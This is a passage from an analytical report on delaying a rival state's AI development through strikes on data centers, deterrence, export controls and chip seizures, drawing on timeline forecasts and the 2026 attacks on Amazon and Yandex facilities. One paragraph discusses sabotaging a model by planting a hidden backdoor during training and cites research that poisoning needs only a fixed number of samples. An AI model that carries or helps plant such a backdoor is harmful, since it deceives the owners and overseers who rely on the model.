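The simulated delay would probably be longer if funding became scarce, because the author assumes that the defender keeps building on its original schedule whatever the cost. Private investors and their insurers would be reluctant to finance a billion-dollar building that a foreign air force had threatened to destroy. The author considers it plausible that a government would pay instead if it thought its survival was at stake, but this is less likely for a smaller state or a government that doubts superintelligence is near.

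The simulation also models only attacks on compute and the plants that make it. A real attacker could target power stations, sabotage training runs with malware, or cripple the rest of the economy with sanctions. Each of these might add to the delay, but some would be much more dangerous to try.

Other assumptions favor the attacker. The results assume that it destroys a given share of a country's compute, however many sites that takes, so they leave out missed targets and failed raids. Destroying 90% of new compute every month for years would also be hard, because the owner would learn from the first attacks and stop putting its chips in a few dozen large, well-known buildings.

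The most important assumption is that AI speeds up its own research. According to the author, as long as this feedback continues, methods would improve too fast for states to hold a rival back indefinitely. If the feedback turned out to be weak, a given attack would delay the rival for longer.

The evidence since then suggests that it is strong. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the group's forecasts earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its members, now gave even odds of an "automated coder" by mid-2028 instead of late 2029, meaning an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. The forecasts hardly changed in August.

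Then METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI is already speeding up AI progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean roughly a system that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance for 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nobody slowed down and nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028.

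This matters for the simulation because it takes its model of software progress and its milestones from the AI Futures Project. If the November forecasts are right, the last year of development may already have begun. The three-year ceiling would then apply to an attack today, and strikes on chip factories would have lost much of their value.

Faster progress also shortens the delay from any given loss of chips. In the stock model, cutting deliveries tenfold causes a delay of about 27 months when the number of chips needed halves every eight months, but only 13 months when it halves every four. But the AI systems that are speeding up research run on the same chips, so a country that lost most of its chips would also lose much of the speed-up. It is uncertain how much of the speed-up a small pooled stock of chips could sustain.

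The forecasts are still rough. The simulation needs a figure for the effective compute at which AI can take over research, and if that figure is wrong, the estimated delay will be wrong too. The forecasters have had trouble finding it. They originally derived it from the length of the coding tasks that models could complete, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what task length would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any would. By August they preferred to extrapolate how much AI was speeding up programmers' work.

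### Is delay enough?

Government planners have begun considering these questions. In September 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former US national security official, listed cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, bombing among Washington's options if China were about to reach human-level AI first, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. The longest debate about whether such attacks could work is over MAIM, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal that rival powers deter each other by threatening sabotage.

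MIRI thinks that sabotage would slow a determined state but not stop it. Its essay lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawing on work by the scholar Michael Mazarr. There must be a red line that nobody can avoid crossing to get the forbidden thing, that outsiders can monitor, and that the deterrer can explain clearly. The deterrer must also be able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the target would gain, and the target must care about what it stands to lose and gain.

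Delay is a weak deterrent mainly because it is small compared with what a state could gain or lose. In MAIM's own account, a state that wins the race could dominate everyone else permanently, and a state that loses could be conquered or destroyed. The threat of a two-year setback won't stop a leader who believes this. MIRI expects that the state trying to deter a rival would then have to threaten things unrelated to AI, which is deterrence by punishment and far more likely to lead to war.

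MIRI also describes tabletop exercises in which people play the governments of the United States and China. The players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both. The essay's author had never seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped AI development. This is weak evidence, as the author acknowledges. There were few games, and the results partly reflect what the organizers already believed, because somebody has to decide during play how well each attack works.

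In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that a government can be much less confident in sabotage than in nuclear retaliation, which is nearly certain to cause terrible damage. The owner can rebuild a destroyed data center or move the training run to another one, and a sufficiently motivated military could put its machines underground. Wildeford and Delaney think these doubts also make the threat of sabotage less believable, because a state that isn't sure its attack would work has less reason to risk retaliation.

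Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND have a different objection. A state loses its AI program whether it obeys the threat or defies it and is attacked, so if that is the worst that can happen, it may as well defy the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and try to answer it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that defiance would hurt a state more than this. Besides slowing its own research to pay for defenses, the state would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate and building bunkers, and rivals could then more easily justify stronger measures. They don't believe any state that expected this would pursue superintelligence whatever the consequences. Even if one did, they think sabotage could push it toward safer methods, because rivals would save their harshest threats for the most dangerous methods, especially an intelligence recursion.

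They also dispute how much time an attacker would have. MIRI worries that a recursion might finish before anyone outside noticed and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. The recent forecasts are consistent with this but allow little time. The AI Futures Project's members give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass the best human experts at almost every task before 2028, which would be within about a year of the first superhuman AI researcher.

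The two camps disagree less than they seem to about the length of the delay. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to hold off the most destabilizing projects for "some years", and the strike simulation gives one to five. They disagree about how useful that delay would be, which depends on the goal. If the aim is to keep one country from getting far ahead, two years could be plenty. The United States and China are perhaps six months apart, so the delay would erase the leader's advantage and much of the reason to race. But delaying one country by two years accomplishes very little if the aim is to keep everyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which Yudkowsky thought could easily take thirty years.

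MIRI accepts that deterrence could work on cautious leaders, who may not start a project they think will most likely end in ruins, even if the prize is large enough that a gambler would. But MIRI would rather set the red line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the gathering of large numbers of them in one place, which are easier to watch than research. Acting at that point also reduces deliveries before the target has a large stock, which is when delays are longest in both the stock model and the simulation. The drawback is that everyone would wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI.

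In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later estimated how likely the whole argument is to hold, using the example of a United States that leads in AI and a China that wants to stop it. Delaney gives about a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it powerless. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these probabilities give about 25%. They are one researcher's judgment, and six months is a modest standard for success. Delaney also mentored the person who wrote the strike simulation, so the critics and the simulation are not fully independent.

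Calculations of rebuilding time don't fully apply to one kind of sabotage. An attacker could plant a hidden flaw in a model during training, or merely claim to have done so. The owner would still have the model, but might not trust it with weapons or military planning, which is where a decisive advantage would have to come from. Delaney lists this among the reasons to think that sabotage could work. It may also require few resources. Help Net Security reports that researchers have found that corrupting a language model takes about the same number of poisoned samples however large the training data are. The owner could clean the data and retrain the model to remove a known flaw, so the result is still only a delay, but it could last much longer if the owner suspects a flaw and can't find it.

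How well a second or third round of strikes would work depends on how the target reacts. The simulation's author expects an attacked country to scatter its projects among hardened sites under military control, leaving less for the next strike to hit. In the stock model, if the enforcer destroys 30% of the chips each month for the first year but only 10% a month after that, because the owner has hidden them better, the limit fails after about 19 months instead of 32.

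In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM suggested that rival states might prevent this by agreement. They could keep their compute in a few large places, disclose how much they have, and leave it unfortified, because each would feel safer knowing it could stop the other. This would keep the targets visible, but the countries the threat is supposed to restrain would have to agree to it, and a country that has just been bombed is unlikely to do so.

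## What happened when data centers were attacked in 2026?

In the strike models, the modeler chooses what share of a country's compute an attacker destroys and how fast the owner rebuilds. There have also been real attacks since March 2026, when Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. In October, Ukrainian drones hit several of Russia's largest data centers. Both attackers were retaliating during a wider war, and neither said it was trying to keep an AI capability from anyone. But the attacks show how owners recover from physical damage.

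### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February, and Iran responded the next day by launching drones at its Gulf neighbors. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), divides its data centers in the United Arab Emirates into three availability zones. Each zone has its own buildings and power, so customers who use more than one can keep working if one fails.

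On the afternoon of March 1, flying objects struck a data center in one zone and set it on fire, according to AWS's public status log (2026). Firefighters cut off the power, including the backup generators. About seventeen hours later a second zone lost power, and Amazon then confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the country. In Bahrain, a drone landed close enough to a data center to damage it. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water used to put out the fires caused further damage.

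Amazon's main storage service can survive the loss of any one zone, and it ran normally after the first strike. When a second zone went out, many attempts to save or fetch files failed. By March 3, engineers had changed the software so that customers could save new files and read them back. Full access to older files required hardware repairs.

Amazon's forecasts of the repair time kept getting longer. On the first day it expected repairs to take several hours, on the second at least a day, and by the end of April several months. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, describes sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain as still mostly offline after more than six months. More than 130 services remained disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, and Amazon had restored five at each. In mid-November its log still listed the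 Emirates region as disrupted.

Some data was permanently lost. On September 15, Amazon gave up on recovering all data that customers had stored only in the first zone hit. Data stored only in Bahrain is also gone, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). Customers there had little chance to rescue it later. MongoDB, which runs its clients' databases on Amazon's machines, reported in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that by April 1 its Bahrain systems had stopped working and it could not move them elsewhere. But Amazon reports that most customers resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. The Emirates, which usually requires domestic companies to keep their data in the country, let some of them send it abroad.

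### Why the repairs took so long

The war is a more likely main reason than a shortage of servers, since Amazon is one of the world's largest buyers of them. Iran fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the Emirates, and crews had to work in buildings that it might hit again. In Bahrain, Iran struck the damaged site again with cruise missiles months after the first attack, and Iranian state media claimed that the site was destroyed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

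Amazon could also serve most of its customers from Europe, Asia or the United States, so it had less reason to hurry. A government that thought its survival depended on one site would presumably take more risks and finish sooner. But nine months is not long for the industry. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new data center in the Emirates takes 22 months even in peacetime.

These were also ordinary cloud facilities. AI data centers are usually far larger, which makes them easier to hit, and they cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity. An attack on one would cost the owner much more, but no case yet shows how long repairs would take.

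### Spreading out the next campus

Before the war, the Emirates planned to put five gigawatts of AI data centers on a single ten-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening the project, with a map of its supposed location. By September officials were revising the plan and would probably spread the data centers across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* lists the protections under discussion, including interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. The most sensitive facilities might go underground or inside mountains, though the country has few mountains.

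G42, the Emirati company in charge, replied that work was progressing as planned. Construction of the first gigawatt has continued, with 200 megawatts due to start running this year. Microsoft is still building another 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI, which was supposed to be the campus's first tenant, had not signed a lease by September.

The attacks scared off some investment but did not stop construction. They also made the next set of targets harder to hit, which is the response expected from an attacked country in the strike simulation. Reuters could not find out how much the changes would add to the cost or the construction time. If scattering and burying the sites adds a year, the threat of attack will have caused a year's delay even at sites that were never hit.

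### Five Russian sites in eleven days

In September Russia began striking Ukrainian data centers and telecom equipment, some of it in central Kyiv. Ukraine answered in October. Its first three attacks hit Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, which runs the country's main search engine and much of its cloud computing. President Volodymyr Zelensky did not explicitly claim the attacks but said that Ukraine responds "in mirror-like fashion", according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*.

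- October 8, Sasovo. A fire shut down a Yandex site with tens of thousands of servers and two of the company's three supercomputers. The site shares its grounds with a machine-tool plant that supplies the arms industry, and The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* leaves open which of them Ukraine was aiming at.
- October 9, Kaluga. Drones disabled several modules of a 63-megawatt Yandex complex with more than 3,800 server racks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*.
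- October 11, Vladimir. Yandex had to shut down the whole site, which held its third supercomputer.
- October 14, Balakovo. The target belonged to Sberbank, the country's largest bank and Yandex's main rival in AI. Sberbank confirmed the attack and said that its services were running normally.
- October 18, Leningrad region. A drone hit a data center of VK, a social media company, which also reported no disruption.

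The sites held roughly 11% of Russia's data center capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). That figure comes from the newspaper's earlier article about Yandex, published on October 12, before the last two strikes, so it probably covers only the three Yandex sites. It is also an upper limit on the damage, because only some of the modules at Kaluga failed.

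The attack on Yandex immediately left people unable to pay in shops or open their stored photographs, and it took down the websites of many companies that rent Yandex's servers. Sberbank's Balakovo site was still under construction, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, so there may have been less to damage there. Some commentators instead thought Sberbank had protected its buildings better.

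### How Yandex got its services back

Yandex recovered mostly by moving its work to other machines. The government helped it find standby sites for its most important systems, according to *После атак на дата-центры «Яндекс» восстановил все сервисы* (2026), on the Russian news site iXBT. Engineers also opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, a job that normally takes months, according to the company's December account in Vedomosti, *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). The new zone offered fewer services than the old ones. By October 30, about three weeks after the first strike, every Yandex service was available again with its main functions.

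Data recovery depended on whether other copies existed. Yandex's file-storage service keeps copies of each file at different sites, and one surviving copy is enough to restore it. Engineers spent weeks reassembling racks of drives and repairing damaged fragments. By the end of November they had restored access to 99.99% of the files, and the company had not confirmed any case in which every copy was lost. Business customers of Yandex's cloud had to arrange their own backups, and some had not. Yandex could not recover 2.84% of the affected customer data, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026). Customers who had switched on Yandex's backup tools lost nothing, and the company now switches these tools on by default. Both percentages come from Yandex.

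The damaged sites will take longer to restore. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that an industry source for the newspaper Kommersant expected deliveries of replacement equipment to take up to six months, and that other companies thought it nearly impossible to get large numbers of servers before the end of the year. The Moscow Times also says repairing all the damage will take up to six months. If that is right, the sites will be fully repaired by about April 2027.

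### The three supercomputers

The condition of Yandex's supercomputers matters most for AI because they train the company's language models. All three, Chervonenkis, Lyapunov and Galushkin, were in buildings that caught fire or shut down. Two accounts of their condition appeared within two weeks of each other.

Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) reports the views of four computing specialists, who were convinced that Yandex's servers had suffered serious damage even if the flames never reached them. Yandex cools its servers by blowing filtered outside air past them. Soot conducts electricity, and the metal lines on a circuit board are so close together that particles landing between them can cause short circuits. Smoke can also corrode the contacts. The specialists thought that cleaning would take months and that replacing ruined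 Nvidia chips could take years. Yandex had started to install liquid cooling, which is safer in a fire, but they doubted that it had finished.

On October 26, Yandex announced that the supercomputers were undamaged. It had removed them from the old buildings and was installing them at new sites, where they would continue training models, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). Yandex did not disclose the new locations.

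Neither account is independent evidence of the machines' condition. The specialists gave their opinions within a week of the strikes and based them on the design of the cooling system. Yandex could see the hardware, but it is a listed company with an incentive to reassure its investors. Photographs confirm the fires and website outages confirm the shutdowns, but neither shows whether smoke damaged the circuit boards.

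The move, at least, is quite believable, because a few trucks could carry the machines. Their combined peak speed is about 70 petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) in the high-precision arithmetic used to rank supercomputers. They run on Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020 that peaks at 19.5 teraflops (trillions of operations per second) in that format, so they contain about 3,600 chips. With the usual eight chips per server, Yandex had to move about 450 servers.

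The three machines have about as much AI computing power as 1,100 H100s, less than 2% of what Huawei has at Horinger. They could still complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run, the upper limit in the MIRI draft, in about a month. If Yandex's statement is true, the strikes interrupted its training only for the time needed to install the machines at their new sites. If the specialists were right, Russia lost a large part of the AI hardware it had publicly disclosed. Ukraine may not know which account is true either. If the machines survived, it would have to find the new sites before it could strike them again.

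### Why Russia can't easily buy more

Nvidia's suppliers now produce in about half an hour as much computing power as these three supercomputers have. At the 2025 price of an H100, the same amount would cost about $35 million. A company worth $16 billion can afford that but would have difficulty finding a seller.

Western sanctions bar sales of advanced chips to Russia, so buyers pay extra to get them through intermediaries in other countries. They must first find a seller who is not afraid of being punished, the Russian technology expert Mikhail Klimarev says in *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report republished by KSL. In September, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said difficulty buying such chips was the biggest reason Russia lags behind the United States and China in AI. Sberbank is negotiating with Chinese chipmakers, but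 programmers everywhere have built their AI tools on Nvidia's CUDA software, and one of Gref's deputies considers this reliance on CUDA an even greater problem than the hardware.

The age of the chips is consistent with this. Chervonenkis was the 19th most powerful supercomputer in the world in 2021 and is now 101st. Still, "years" seems a long time to replace 3,600 old chips, or to buy about a third as many newer ones, if the buyer is willing to pay smugglers. An estimate of years would be much more plausible for a site with 100,000 chips.

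### Since late October

Ukraine hit at least one more Russian site before the end of October, a government data center at Gorodets that reportedly holds tax records. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone attacks hammer Russia's finance ministry data center* puts it more than 600 miles from the front. After that, the attacks on Russian data centers seem to have paused. Vedomosti's December account mentions none after October 18, but it also omits Gorodets, so it is incomplete.

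Russia has continued to attack data centers. On December 2 its defense ministry reported a drone strike on one in Dnipro that it said Ukraine's army used to process satellite images and other intelligence, according to CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026). A day later the ministry claimed another hit, at Vyshhorod near Kyiv, according to Zvezda's *Российские дроны поразили центр обработки данных в Киевской области* (2026). These are Russia's own claims of success, and they don't include what the Ukrainians managed to repair. That information would be especially useful because Russia's strikes have gone on for about three months and are the nearest thing to a sustained campaign against data centers so far.

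Ukraine's digital minister says the country is moving digital infrastructure underground, and Russia has similar plans. On November 2, President Vladimir Putin ordered commercial data center operators to hold 10% of their capacity in reserve for use in an attack or an internet shutdown.

### Buildings, chips, services and data

| | Amazon in the Gulf | Yandex in Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power | Mostly offline after six months, no completion date | Full repair forecast to take up to six months |
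| Chips and servers | Amazon is replacing damaged equipment, no date given | New equipment could take up to six months; supercomputers undamaged, according to Yandex |
| Services | Most customers resumed work in other regions | Main functions back in about three weeks |
| Data | Lost if held only in Bahrain or in one Emirati zone | 2.84% of affected cloud data lost; backed-up data survived |

In both cases services came back long before the buildings did, because services need only working machines somewhere and a copy of the data. An enforcer who attacks a data center may therefore fail to stop people from using an existing AI model, because the developer may have a backup of the weights elsewhere. Training is easier to disrupt, but Yandex says it saved its chips, and it was installing them at new sites within three weeks.

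Amazon could buy any hardware it wanted but still had not restored its sites after half a year, while Yandex, which was under sanctions, restored its main services in three weeks. Yandex had to recover quickly because most of its customers were in its home country and it had nowhere else to send them. The comparison suggests that spare machines and the owner's determination matter more than access to chips in the first months after an attack. Sanctions should matter more later, once the spare machines are in use and the owner needs new ones.

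Russia may already be close to that point. Its cloud providers are almost 90% full, and Moscow has only about 50 megawatts of free data center capacity, less than the Kaluga site alone, according to UA.News' *Российский бизнес срочно ищет зарубежные дата-центры после ударов украинских дронов*. Yandex's fast recovery used up some of this spare capacity. If Ukraine had repeated the October strikes in November and December, Russia would have had fewer idle machines to use after each round, and the replacement equipment would not yet have arrived. Replacing the lost machines would then have taken longer than the gap between attacks, which is one of the conditions for attrition. Ukraine has enough drones to do this, as its strikes on refineries show, but it apparently didn't try.

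A longer campaign would also have given Russian companies more reason to move their computing abroad. Some have begun to do so, mainly to Kazakhstan and Belarus. Yandex could move its supercomputers too if a neighboring country were willing to host them. Ukraine would then have to persuade that country's government to shut them down, or bomb a country it is not at war with.

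## Can export controls and seizures keep AI chips from being bought again?

Export controls reduce deliveries of new chips but leave a country with the chips it already has. In the stock model, reducing deliveries delayed the target more than raising the rate of destruction did. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since October 2022, with mixed results. Chinese companies pay more for fewer chips and complain about the shortage, but they can still buy them, and their best models are only months behind the American ones.

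### Four years of changing rules

The first rules barred sales to China of chips above certain performance limits, so Nvidia designed slower versions that stayed under them. The US Commerce Department tightened the limits in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the new ones. Nvidia legally delivered roughly one million chips to China in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In April 2025, the department began requiring a license even for the H20. It let sales resume in July 2025, but then the Chinese government restricted imports.

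In January 2026 Commerce also made the H200, a better chip, eligible for sale to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Officials review each application, shipments to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive, an outside laboratory must test the chips in the United States, and the government collects a 25% tariff. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, let in only some of the chips. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland.

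Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, and then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. The US government still bans sales of the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

The latest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because US officials think buyers there are especially likely to pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates among the countries covered, with an exception for preapproved companies. Exporters already needed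 a license for about 40 other countries, and for Chinese companies taking delivery anywhere in the world, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

The rules have changed several times. Chinese companies could legally buy the H20 in March 2025, could not in May, and had Washington's permission again in July. A buyer who cannot get a license this year can reasonably hope for one next year, and so has less reason to give up.

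### How many chips got through

Nobody counts smuggled chips directly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate, a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI compute in China.

Epoch reached this figure by combining two estimates. The first starts with the roughly 157,000 chips, equal to 282,000 H100s, that prosecutors and journalists say left the legal supply chain. Epoch lowers this number to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second starts with dealers in China, who can sell the chips legally and have spoken to reporters. Epoch multiplies the likely number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the likely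 number of chips each sells (roughly 200 to 12,000 a year), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives about 700,000.

The two results are close, but both draw on some of the same chips and news stories. The weakest input is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch assumes this share is about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

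Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch's. CNAS (2025), the think tank that published Egan's paper, put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk extended that work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch used the CNAS method for counting dealers.

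Customs records provide more independent evidence. Epoch AI found in September that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was all AI servers, sold at the same price per unit of computing power as in the largest criminal case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents from Malaysia alone. Small buyers also obtain restricted chips. The investigative nonprofit C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, in contracts that appear in government records.

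Smuggling also seems to have grown quickly. Epoch's median estimate rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of chips rose much less, from 169,000 to 280,000, because smugglers switched to more powerful Blackwell chips. Smuggling the same number of chips therefore provides more computing power as newer chips replace older ones. Export rules also contributed to the growth. While the H20 ban lasted, dealers reportedly sold more than $1 billion of smuggled chips in about three months.

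### Prosecutions and seizures

Two companies account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch's list of known cases. One is the American server maker Super Micro Computer. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder and two other men who worked for it with conspiring to smuggle Nvidia chips to China. They allegedly sold $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia that was supposed to be the final customer, and at least $510 million worth went on to China, according to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*.

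Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* identifies the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company. The conspirators allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen the serial-number stickers on real servers, then stuck them on dummies to satisfy inspectors. US officials think Nvidia should have been suspicious because OBON didn't have the roughly 100 megawatts of data center space the order needed. Nvidia replied that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity for America and no cause for alarm.

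The other company is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 or so went, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none went to China.

Most of the other cases are much smaller. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in a case involving 130 servers with B300 chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 1,000 chips. In October US authorities arrested a man on charges of smuggling servers with $300 million of AI chips. Smugglers tend to use similar methods. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes companies that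 looked legitimate, transit through Southeast Asia, and false labels.

These figures cover chips the defendants allegedly sold, most of which are probably still running in China. Seizures are far smaller. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that one Texas investigation had led to the seizure of more than $50 million in Nvidia chips and cash. Even if the full amount had been in chips, it would have equaled about 1,600 H100s, or 0.3% of Epoch's median estimate for smuggling in 2025. Investigators who catch a smuggler can often reconstruct years of earlier shipments, but they can't recover the servers from a country where reselling them is legal.

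Prosecutions can still reduce future deliveries. If Epoch is right about Super Micro, stopping that scheme closed a route that had carried up to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and other server makers will check their customers more carefully. But Epoch finds it unclear whether smuggling fell afterwards. A replacement for OBON needs a registered company, a plausible business plan and a supplier that accepts it.

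### What smugglers charge

Smuggled chips generally sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch. One broker sold about $50 million of servers for more than $103 million, while another added only 28% to an order worth $180 million.

A company with a fixed budget can buy only half as many chips if it has to pay double. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, then in eight months the half-sized cluster will be able to do what the full one could have done today. A 100% premium therefore delays the company by about eight months. A company with more money can avoid the delay by paying the premium on the full number of chips.

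The premium reflects purchases of a few hundred or a few thousand chips, though, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a much larger one. Someone who wanted 100,000 identical chips in one building would attract much more attention and might not find a seller at any price.

### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can also leave the chips abroad and use them over the internet. Until November this was generally legal, because US law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models in Southeast Asian data centers on chips they could not legally have imported.

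*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates that roughly 9 million of the about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 were available to rent. Chinese customers could have used at most that many, and other customers certainly took most of them.

The November rule restricts such rentals for the first time. An exporter needs a license if it knows the chips are going to a data center that will give a Chinese company access to computing power above a set limit, which equals about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centers that share work count as one, and access through a middleman counts too. The rule also covers chips already installed. Data centers that were serving Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

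A cluster of 750 H100s is small for a leading developer but still useful. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, it could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the upper limit in the MIRI draft, in about 15 days, and train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about a month and a half. A customer might also rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centers, or hide behind a company with obscure owners. C4ADS tried to trace who ultimately owns Megaspeed and found a web of owners who may have ties to China. Data centers also have to know what their customers are running, because systems that only recommend products or posts are exempt.

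The rule could still have a large effect. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At about $40,000 for a B300, $44 billion would buy more than a million chips. Nvidia expects no loss, because other customers are waiting to buy the chips. If Nvidia is right, the rule will move computing power away from Chinese companies without reducing the world's supply.

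Cutting off access to rented chips is easier than seizing smuggled ones. The rented chips are in countries whose governments mostly want to stay on good terms with the United States, and a data center can close a customer's account in minutes. For an enforcer who wanted to cut off China in an emergency, it would be better if Alibaba were renting chips in Malaysia than running the same chips in China.

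### Chinese-made chips

Huawei's production of AI chips rose from about 200,000 in 2024 to 800,000 in 2025, and is expected to nearly double to 1.5 million in 2026. The table compares its output with the other sources of chips.

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| H20s that China bought legally before the April 2025 ban | 220,000 | 2024 to April 2025 |
| Smuggled chips, Epoch's median | 480,000 | 2025 |
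| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | November 2026 |
| Huawei's output | 880,000 | 2026 |
| Chips for rent worldwide, to all customers | 9 million | End of 2025 |
| Nvidia's output | 23 million | 2026 |

An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so by delaying the H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong, Beijing kept out almost as much computing power as smugglers had brought in through the end of 2025.

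Huawei's growth has also depended heavily on foreign parts. Epoch AI reports that engineers who took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both. The new Ascend 950 relies much more on Chinese factories.

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, more than factory capacity, now limits Huawei's production of AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that China's chip factories could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if they made nothing else. By 2028 the slower speed of Huawei's chips should matter more than memory, because China's factories can't print circuits as fine as TSMC's. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese companies made, it would produce only about 11% as much computing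 power as Nvidia.

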